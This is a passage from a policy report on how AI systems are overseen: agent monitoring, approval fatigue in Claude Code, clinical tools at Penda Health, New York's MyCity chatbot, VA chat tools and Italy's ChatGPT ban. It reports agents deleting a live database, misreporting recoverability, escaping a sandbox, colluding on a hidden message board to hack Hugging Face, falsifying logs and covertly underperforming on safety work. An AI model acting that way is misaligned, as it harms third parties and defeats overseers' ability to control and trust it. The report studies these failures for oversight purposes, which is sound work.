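Restricted access also makes a company's claims hard to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that "you can't evaluate". Schneier objects that the company withholds details of the flaws and expects people to trust it. Some secrecy is justified because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding consistent totals. The AI Security Institute's tests also show that independent evaluators can examine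 a model before the public gets it.

The restriction seems to have held. Anthropic found no malicious hacking that used a Mythos model in the cases it investigated up to August 2026. One criminal group tried to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, but failed.

The head start was short, though. Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. About 1,500 reported flaws were still open in the Cloud Security Alliance's count, published two days earlier, so the protection now depended heavily on Fable 5's filters. Other companies were also catching up. If Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead was right, a model that only kept pace with the trend would match Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits by about November.

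## Monitoring AI agents at work

Bans and access limits target people who misuse a model, but an AI agent can do damage even when its user means no harm. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. A person can reject a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may delete files before anyone reads its answer.

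Companies rely on five main controls:

- limited permissions: the agent's account can reach only certain files, networks or databases
- human approval: the software stops before a risky step and asks a person to allow it
- logs: the system records the agent's commands, their results and often its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works
- automated review: a classifier or a second model checks the agent's actions, before or after they run
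- shutdown: staff or software can stop one agent, or every agent of the same kind

Limited permissions can work even when nobody is watching, but the other four measures help only if a person or a program notices a problem and responds in time.

### A deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds apps from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself. The app was only a demo, according to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, but the database held real data and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

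The freeze was only an instruction, and Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, so an agent that could edit test data could also erase real data. Within days, the company began giving each app separate development and production databases. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced better rollback tools and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. The Stack quotes him as saying that separating the databases would prevent such deletions "categorically".

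Replit's current documentation says the agent can't modify the production database. But when a user publishes an app, any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables and columns, carry over to the production database. An agent's mistake could therefore still destroy production data if the user publishes without noticing it.

This fix is easier to evaluate than most of the measures in the earlier sections because it doesn't require a control group. An agent without permission to write to a database can't delete anything there. The remaining risk depends on how carefully people check before they click "publish".

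### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic has published the most data on this question, from its coding agent Claude Code. By default, the program used to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether, and The Decoder reports that people delegate more approvals as they gain experience.

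People who approve 97% of requests are not necessarily careless. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some things, but they may be rejecting plans for their design rather than their safety.

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

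Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. It reads the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers had caught only 6 of the commands it let through, so using both checks would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

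The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when agents run longer without interruption. But neither fact easily explains the decline within sessions, since both applied at the start and at the end.

The classifier looks weaker on real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The company collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

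Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people get few enough approval requests to read each one. A company that wants human approval to work should probably reserve it for a handful of decisions a day and use permissions and classifiers for the rest.

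### OpenAI's watch on its own agents

OpenAI gave some of its own staff a model built to work alone as an agent for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour getting out of its sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour.

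OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that examines the whole session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past failures, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and staff judged all the missed misbehaviour to be of low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

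One of those low-severity misses was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to stop. Only a timeout kept it from doing damage. If OpenAI rates severity by actual rather than potential harm, its ratings depend partly on luck.

OpenAI's post also omits the number of sessions reviewed, a breakdown of alerts by severity and the share of alerts that people followed up. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether "no serious circumvention" means the model behaved well or the monitor detected little.

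The biggest gap was that OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which a model could use tools. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their main training runs.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models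 and datasets, mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. These agents were under test rather than in public use, but the break-in tested the same kinds of controls that apply to public products, and OpenAI had several chances to stop it.

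| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes none |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that agents had overloaded | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and added restrictions. Tests resumed on 7 July |
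| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected its agents to the break-in |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Failing to act seems to have been the bigger problem. The 27 June alert was correct, and responders identified the test and the message board behind it. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

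Agents reached the internet again less than 48 hours after OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online. They began extracting data from a Hugging Face server on 11 July and continued until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening (Fortune, 2026). It recognised that its own agents were responsible nine days after the first theft of data and 23 days after the June alert.

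Even the alert on 19 July was about other agents, which were attacking OpenAI's own research computers. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. When they contacted Hugging Face, the two companies found they had both been investigating the same stolen credentials.

Shutting everything down also took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of models mainly responsible, then found another version still running on 29 July.

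### What the logs contained

OpenAI had recorded most of what the agents did. METR's investigators received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. The reasoning was often explicit, and many agents described the attack as outside their task before joining it. The evidence was in OpenAI's records for days, but OpenAI had no system reading them.

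The transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full, with many running to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents mainly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

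The investigators also checked how complete the records were, which few monitoring reports do. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although many transcripts lacked a small part of an agent's work. This check can't detect agents that communicated only through other channels, but METR's searches suggested that those channels carried a small minority of the messages.

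The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, since at least 96 of them, about 7%, contained false records that agents had created on purpose. The ones METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different runs or different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the discrepancy.

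METR took no payment apart from the free computing credits, but OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but the account of who noticed what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone. In late July, shortly before it agreed to this investigation, METR had called for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones, as The Decoder reported.

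### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. Automated monitors must now cover all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors that need little computing power check the model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems that investigate them. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

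OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. This is probably the most important change, because staff would now need a reason to let a run continue. On 27 June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

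Even a monitor that responds within an hour can be too late. On 11 July, agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to their message board within 26 minutes of first extracting data from one of the company's servers. To prevent that kind of damage, a monitor has to detect the agents' preparations.

OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company built the system after studying this incident, so catching the same incident is an easy test. An earlier page also wouldn't have helped if staff had responded as they did in June, when they had two weeks' warning. If most pages turn out to be false alarms, responders may start to dismiss them as readily as Claude Code users approve commands.

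OpenAI also argues that its customers have protections that these agents lacked. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software of its commercial coding product cut attempts to compromise computer systems to less than 1% of the rate in the test set-up. Only OpenAI has measured this effect.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". In its August report, written before the suit, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" but conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

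The agents used previously unknown software flaws, which supports OpenAI's account. But by 6 July the company knew that agents in this test had taken over an internal service, and it restarted the tests the next day. It could have foreseen another escape, though hardly the details of the attack on Hugging Face.

### Counting alerts without counting misses

Suppose a company's monitor reviews a million agent sessions in a month, and staff confirm that 20 of its alerts were serious incidents. The true number of incidents depends on what share of them the monitor catches:

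| Share caught | Confirmed incidents | Missed incidents | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2% | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The alert count is the same in every row of the table. A month without alerts is also weak evidence of safety if the monitor is poor. A monitor with an independent 20% chance of catching each incident would produce no alerts in about 5% of months with 13 incidents.

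Changes in the count are just as hard to interpret, for the same reason that a rise in account bans can mean either more misuse or better detection. OpenAI's alerts should have increased after August because its monitors cover more work. If they didn't, the agents' behaviour may have improved, or the new monitors may not work.

A company can estimate how many incidents its monitoring misses by planting some, as Anthropic did with its testers, or by having people read a random sample of sessions that produced no alert. As with the weapons filters, planted cases may not resemble real ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, though Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

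Some failures involve no forbidden action for a monitor to flag. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

Alert counts are still useful for deciding how many responders to employ, and each confirmed alert proves that a particular failure can happen. The counts would be more informative if companies also published the number of sessions reviewed, the share of planted incidents caught and the time until somebody stopped the agent. The time matters because people do not always stop the agent after a correct alert. The alert on 27 June would count as a success, although the tests were still running three weeks later.

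## How clinics and public bodies supervise the systems they use

A clinic or city government that rents a language model makes many decisions that the developer can't, although it usually can't retrain the model. It chooses the model's tasks, trains the staff, decides who checks the answers, tests the system under local conditions and can switch it off.

The best evidence on these decisions comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool AI Consult uses an OpenAI model to check clinicians' work, and researchers have published several studies of it.

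### The first version of AI Consult

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024, Penda gave these officers a button that sent their notes to a language model for comment. Penda's quality team then audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review that found more problems. Physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The tool had given actively harmful advice in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, it had fully removed a risk that was present in the clinician's own notes. At a true rate of 7.8%, an audit of 100 cases would almost certainly have found some harmful advice, so the two sets of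 reviewers probably applied different standards.

Penda was more worried that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. The second version, introduced in January 2025, therefore runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews the notes so far and returns one of three signals:

- green: no concerns, shown as a tick
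- yellow: moderate concerns, shown as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore
- red: a safety-critical problem, shown in a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge

The clinician still makes every decision. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Early versions raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts. Once the tool was in use, staff watching clinicians at work found that it responded too slowly, which earlier testing had missed.

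### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the rollout of this version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool, who handled 20,589 visits, and 49 without it, who handled 18,990.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main study period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

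Patients treated with the tool did not clearly do better. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of them said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care, because those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for help outside Penda (7.9% against 12.3%).

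AI Consult also ran silently for the control group and logged the alerts it would have shown. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain, died after the tool had logged several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. An infant in the treatment group died after red alerts recommended oxygen, but Penda doesn't know whether the clinician saw them. Two deaths are too few to tell whether the tool saves lives, but they help explain why some people object to withholding a safeguard from a control group.

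OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. The raters did not know which group each note came from, which limits the bias this could cause. They saw only the notes, which is a bigger problem. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and those who used it wrote longer notes, so some of the errors it appeared to prevent may have been gaps in the record rather than mistakes in care.

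### Was it the tool or the coaching?

In the first month, clinicians received training on AI Consult but no ongoing encouragement to use it. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. It began at 35% to 40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians often didn't see the alerts or didn't act on them.

From March, Penda appointed a champion for the tool at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. It also taught them to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had left to collect medicine. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the control group.

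| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (training only) | Reduction in the main period (with coaching) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence that coaching works. That is plausible, but the study randomized only the clinicians, not the order of the two periods. During the first month, Penda also rewrote the prompts and made the tool faster, and clinicians became more used to it. Chance could also explain the difference between the periods in diagnosis and treatment, because the margins of error on those figures are wide.

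The main result doesn't isolate the tool's effect either, because it compares clinicians who had AI Consult and coaching with clinicians who had neither. Learning to write notes promptly might have prevented some errors without any AI. Penda could have separated the two effects by adding one group with only the tool and another with only similar coaching.

### The later trial

A second randomised trial came closer to testing the tool alone because it added no incentives to use AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They again randomised the clinical officers (103 in this trial). Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from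 a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of those in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group.

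The result rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. AI Consult might still help with problems that take longer to appear. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without it. Missing such a defect might not have caused a treatment failure within two weeks.

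As in the first study, the notes improved. When clinicians had the tool, reviewers of 2,000 encounters were more likely to find the diagnosis, treatment plan and record satisfactory. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, though these figures exclude the cost of building and supporting the system.

The trial also tested human review. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases. Clinicians therefore rejected a lot of good advice, which supports Penda's case for coaching.

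The trial may have understated the benefit because it began four days after the earlier study ended. Some clinicians in the new control group had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult. Korom and colleagues believe these clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, which would have made the two groups more alike. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the research, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

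### When better notes don't mean better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ratings of notes can mislead. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan for each patient and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. For safety, nobody used the model's advice to treat anyone.

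Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback helped. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the revised plans included fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

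The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought them closer to the doctor's plan. They had less training than Penda's clinical officers and used a different tool, so the result doesn't apply directly to Nairobi. But it makes the fall in errors that Korom and colleagues found in Penda's notes weaker evidence of better care. As with the Claude Code users who approved dangerous commands, a person who has the final say may still be poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

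### New York's MyCity chatbot

In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on Microsoft's cloud platform to answer business owners' questions. Its users were members of the public who often could not judge the answers. In 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY found that it gave illegal advice. According to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and told employers they could take a share of workers' tips.

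City officials had known that wrong answers were a risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes the small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, who alluded to a lawsuit over an Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer and said the government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time". A contractor on the project recalled that the question in every conversation with Kim was "How do we get to yes?" The city left the chatbot online after the journalists published their findings.

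Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, argued that improvements would make New York's business chatbot the best of its kind, according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business chatbot*. Improving a system while people use it can be reasonable, as Penda showed, but Penda's clinicians could overrule the tool. Disclaimers are a weak substitute for that check. A shopkeeper who asks about tips because she doesn't know the law can't tell from a disclaimer whether the answer is wrong.

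The city could have tested any correction at little expense by having its lawyers write a few hundred questions with known answers, put them to the chatbot after every update, and publish the share it got wrong. The lawyers would have needed to vary the wording and add new questions, because a developer can easily block the exact questions in a newspaper story without fixing the fault. The city could also have restricted the chatbot to finding official pages until it passed the test.

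In January 2026, nearly two years after the investigation, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to end the chatbot. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that its maintenance cost was unclear. The city had not yet set a date for taking it down. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) notes that Mamdani used the chatbot as an example of waste while explaining a $12 billion budget gap, to which it had contributed almost nothing.

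The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* gives much larger figures, which cover the whole MyCity platform for public services. The auditors concluded that the city had managed the platform poorly and spent $100 million on it.

Removing the chatbot stops its bad advice. The harm it did depended on how many landlords and employers acted on that advice, which the journalists' tests couldn't measure. Some business owners may now ask ChatGPT instead, and its answers about New York law could be better or worse than the chatbot's.

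### Veterans' hospitals without a way to count errors

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a large public health service for veterans. Its staff are allowed to use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General, the department's independent watchdog, warned of a potential risk to patients in *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memo published in January. It issued its full findings in June.

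Staff were using the tools for medical work. Inspectors found 135 prompts in an internal prompt-sharing app, 79 of them clinical. Most of the clinical prompts were for drafting medical notes, and others were for summarising patients' care. The department had no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for such work, according to the full report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

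The department had already classed a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, as "high-impact". That label requires testing before use, continuing monitoring, staff training and human oversight. Staff used the chat tools to draft the same kind of notes, but the department did not apply the label to those tools. Officials compared them to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text instead of finding existing pages, and that text can end up in a patient's record.

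The most serious finding concerned risk tracking. Inspectors found no mention of AI in the health service's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. This is almost no evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and the medical records did not label the notes a model had drafted. Someone investigating a wrong dose could have recorded a medication error without learning that a chatbot had introduced it.

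One official told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". There is a case for this, since a doctor who uses a chat tool to tidy up a letter shouldn't need a committee's approval. But an individual doctor can't see when colleagues in ten other hospitals have had the same problem with a tool. The review shows that the department couldn't detect harm from the tools, but the inspectors didn't document any injuries.

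The department's health chief agreed in principle to define permitted clinical uses. He fully accepted the other two recommendations, to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and to add AI risks to existing safety programmes. The target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning. Officials have brought patient-safety staff into a committee that assesses AI, and they plan to add an AI category to the reporting system.

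The new category will help only when staff realise that AI played a part. Labelling AI-drafted notes automatically would be more useful, because investigators could then compare error rates between labelled and unlabelled notes. They would still have to allow for the possibility that staff use the tools for easier or harder cases.

### Twenty systems and how people oversee them

Few organisations have published as much about their oversight as Penda. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 AI systems in use and sorted the systems by how much a person can change the final output. The collection includes image classifiers and other software as well as language models.

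| Level of human oversight | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's output is final | 4 | Software sends an older person a report on their physical risks |
| The AI decides some cases, people decide the rest | 4 | Software denies simple insurance claims when its confidence is high, and an analyst handles the others |
| A person must approve the output | 5 | Credit officers accept or reject a recommendation on a loan |
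| A person leads and may use the output | 7 | A radiologist considers the software's findings when writing a report |

The researchers also recorded rules from outside the immediate task, ranging from a developer's improvised checks to binding regulation. All four fully automatic systems were regulated. Most of the practitioners couldn't name any best-practice guidelines for governing AI, though many could name a law or industry standard they followed.

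None of this shows which arrangement works. Jorgensen and colleagues say their collection can't support conclusions about effectiveness and leave that to future research. They found participants partly through personal contacts and couldn't verify what participants told them.

The scheme can also make oversight look stronger than it is. It places a local government chatbot in the group with the most human oversight, apparently because residents decide what to do with its answers. MyCity would probably have been placed there for the same reason. Adding a category for whether the person can recognise a wrong answer would separate a radiologist, who is more likely to notice one, from a shopkeeper.

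### Monitoring by capability

When staff can create a new use for a language model by typing a prompt, as they can at the VA, checking each use separately becomes impractical. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals instead monitor capabilities such as summarising, translating or answering questions. A hospital would pool results from all tasks that use the same model and capability.

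Suppose a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft appointment notes and write discharge instructions. Reviewers normally find about 5 serious omissions a month in each task, but this month they find 9 in each. A count of 9 or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time in any one task, so each team might not worry about its own result. But the combined total is 27 instead of the usual 15, and a total of 27 or more would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. In a similar imagined example, Kellogg and colleagues describe a hospital that traces the omissions to very long records and fixes all three tasks by shortening the input.

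Pooling can also hide a problem. If one task had 13 omissions and the other two had the usual 5 each, the total of 23 would look less alarming than the 13 alone. A hospital would therefore need to watch both the separate and the combined counts. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

Under one proposal, a second model would screen the outputs and people would review the cases it flags. This would keep the cost down but leave the hospital dependent on the second model's error rates. Professionals would also practise important tasks without AI, because a hospital whose staff have lost the skill can't easily switch off a failing model.

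The proposal is sensible, but Kellogg and colleagues haven't tested whether it catches more errors or protects patients. A hospital could find out by planting known errors in several tasks and comparing how quickly each kind of monitoring detects them. It would first need a record of which tasks staff give the model, which the VA did not have.

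## Banning a chatbot: Italy's orders against ChatGPT and Replika

In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority, usually called the Garante, cut off two companies' chatbots for the whole country, which is the bluntest way for a regulator to make a company act. It issued an order on 2 February against Replika, an app that gives each user an AI friend or romantic partner, and another on 30 March against ChatGPT. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, and economists used the interruption to estimate the economic losses such a ban causes.

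### What the authority objected to in ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, including 440 Italians. The Garante opened an inquiry after press reports about the fault, but its objections went much further. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its final decision on the case, lists four:

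- OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, many of whom had never used ChatGPT
- it had no legal basis for training its models on personal data
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people
- users had to be at least 13, but OpenAI did not check their ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers

The Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which was not strictly a ban on ChatGPT. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, remained available. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

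### What OpenAI changed to reopen

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the block lifted. The age checks and the information campaign had later deadlines. The table combines some of these conditions.

| What the Garante demanded | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| A notice about training on personal data, visible before registration | Published a notice and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
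| A way for users and non-users to object to this training | Offered online forms |
| A way to correct false information about a person, or delete it if correction was impossible | Accepted requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction |
| A legal basis for training other than the contract with the user | Chose "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| An age gate that excluded minors by their declared age | Blocked people who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed |
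| Proper age verification, starting by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an outside company |
| A campaign in the national media by 15 May, agreed with the Garante | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without agreeing them first |

The age gate was weaker than the one the Garante had asked for, because a 15-year-old could get in by confirming that a parent had agreed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports that the Garante still accepted the reopening and acknowledged "the steps forward".

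OpenAI had started some of these changes before the order. In February 2023 it created an online form for opting out of training and drafted an assessment of its legal basis. The age checks are the clearest effect of the Garante's intervention. OpenAI had none before the order, and it introduced Yoti's checks only for users in Italy. If it had been planning them anyway, it would probably have used them in other countries too.

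The block seems to have given the Garante much of its leverage. OpenAI responded to all seven conditions for reopening within 17 days, but the campaign was due after the reopening, and OpenAI handled it so poorly that the Garante later fined the company. OpenAI also arranged the Yoti checks after access had returned, however, which weakens the contrast.

### The fine that a court annulled

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million:

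- €9 million for failures on legal basis, transparency and age checks
- €5.68 million for the inadequate campaign
- €320,000 for not reporting the March data breach to the Garante

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation and had not expected ChatGPT to become a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply with privacy law before it processes people's data, however popular its product becomes.

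The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court's full reasoning, published later, shows that it did not consider the substance of the decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm analysis, explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the annulment and before the full reasoning was available, interpreted the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision.

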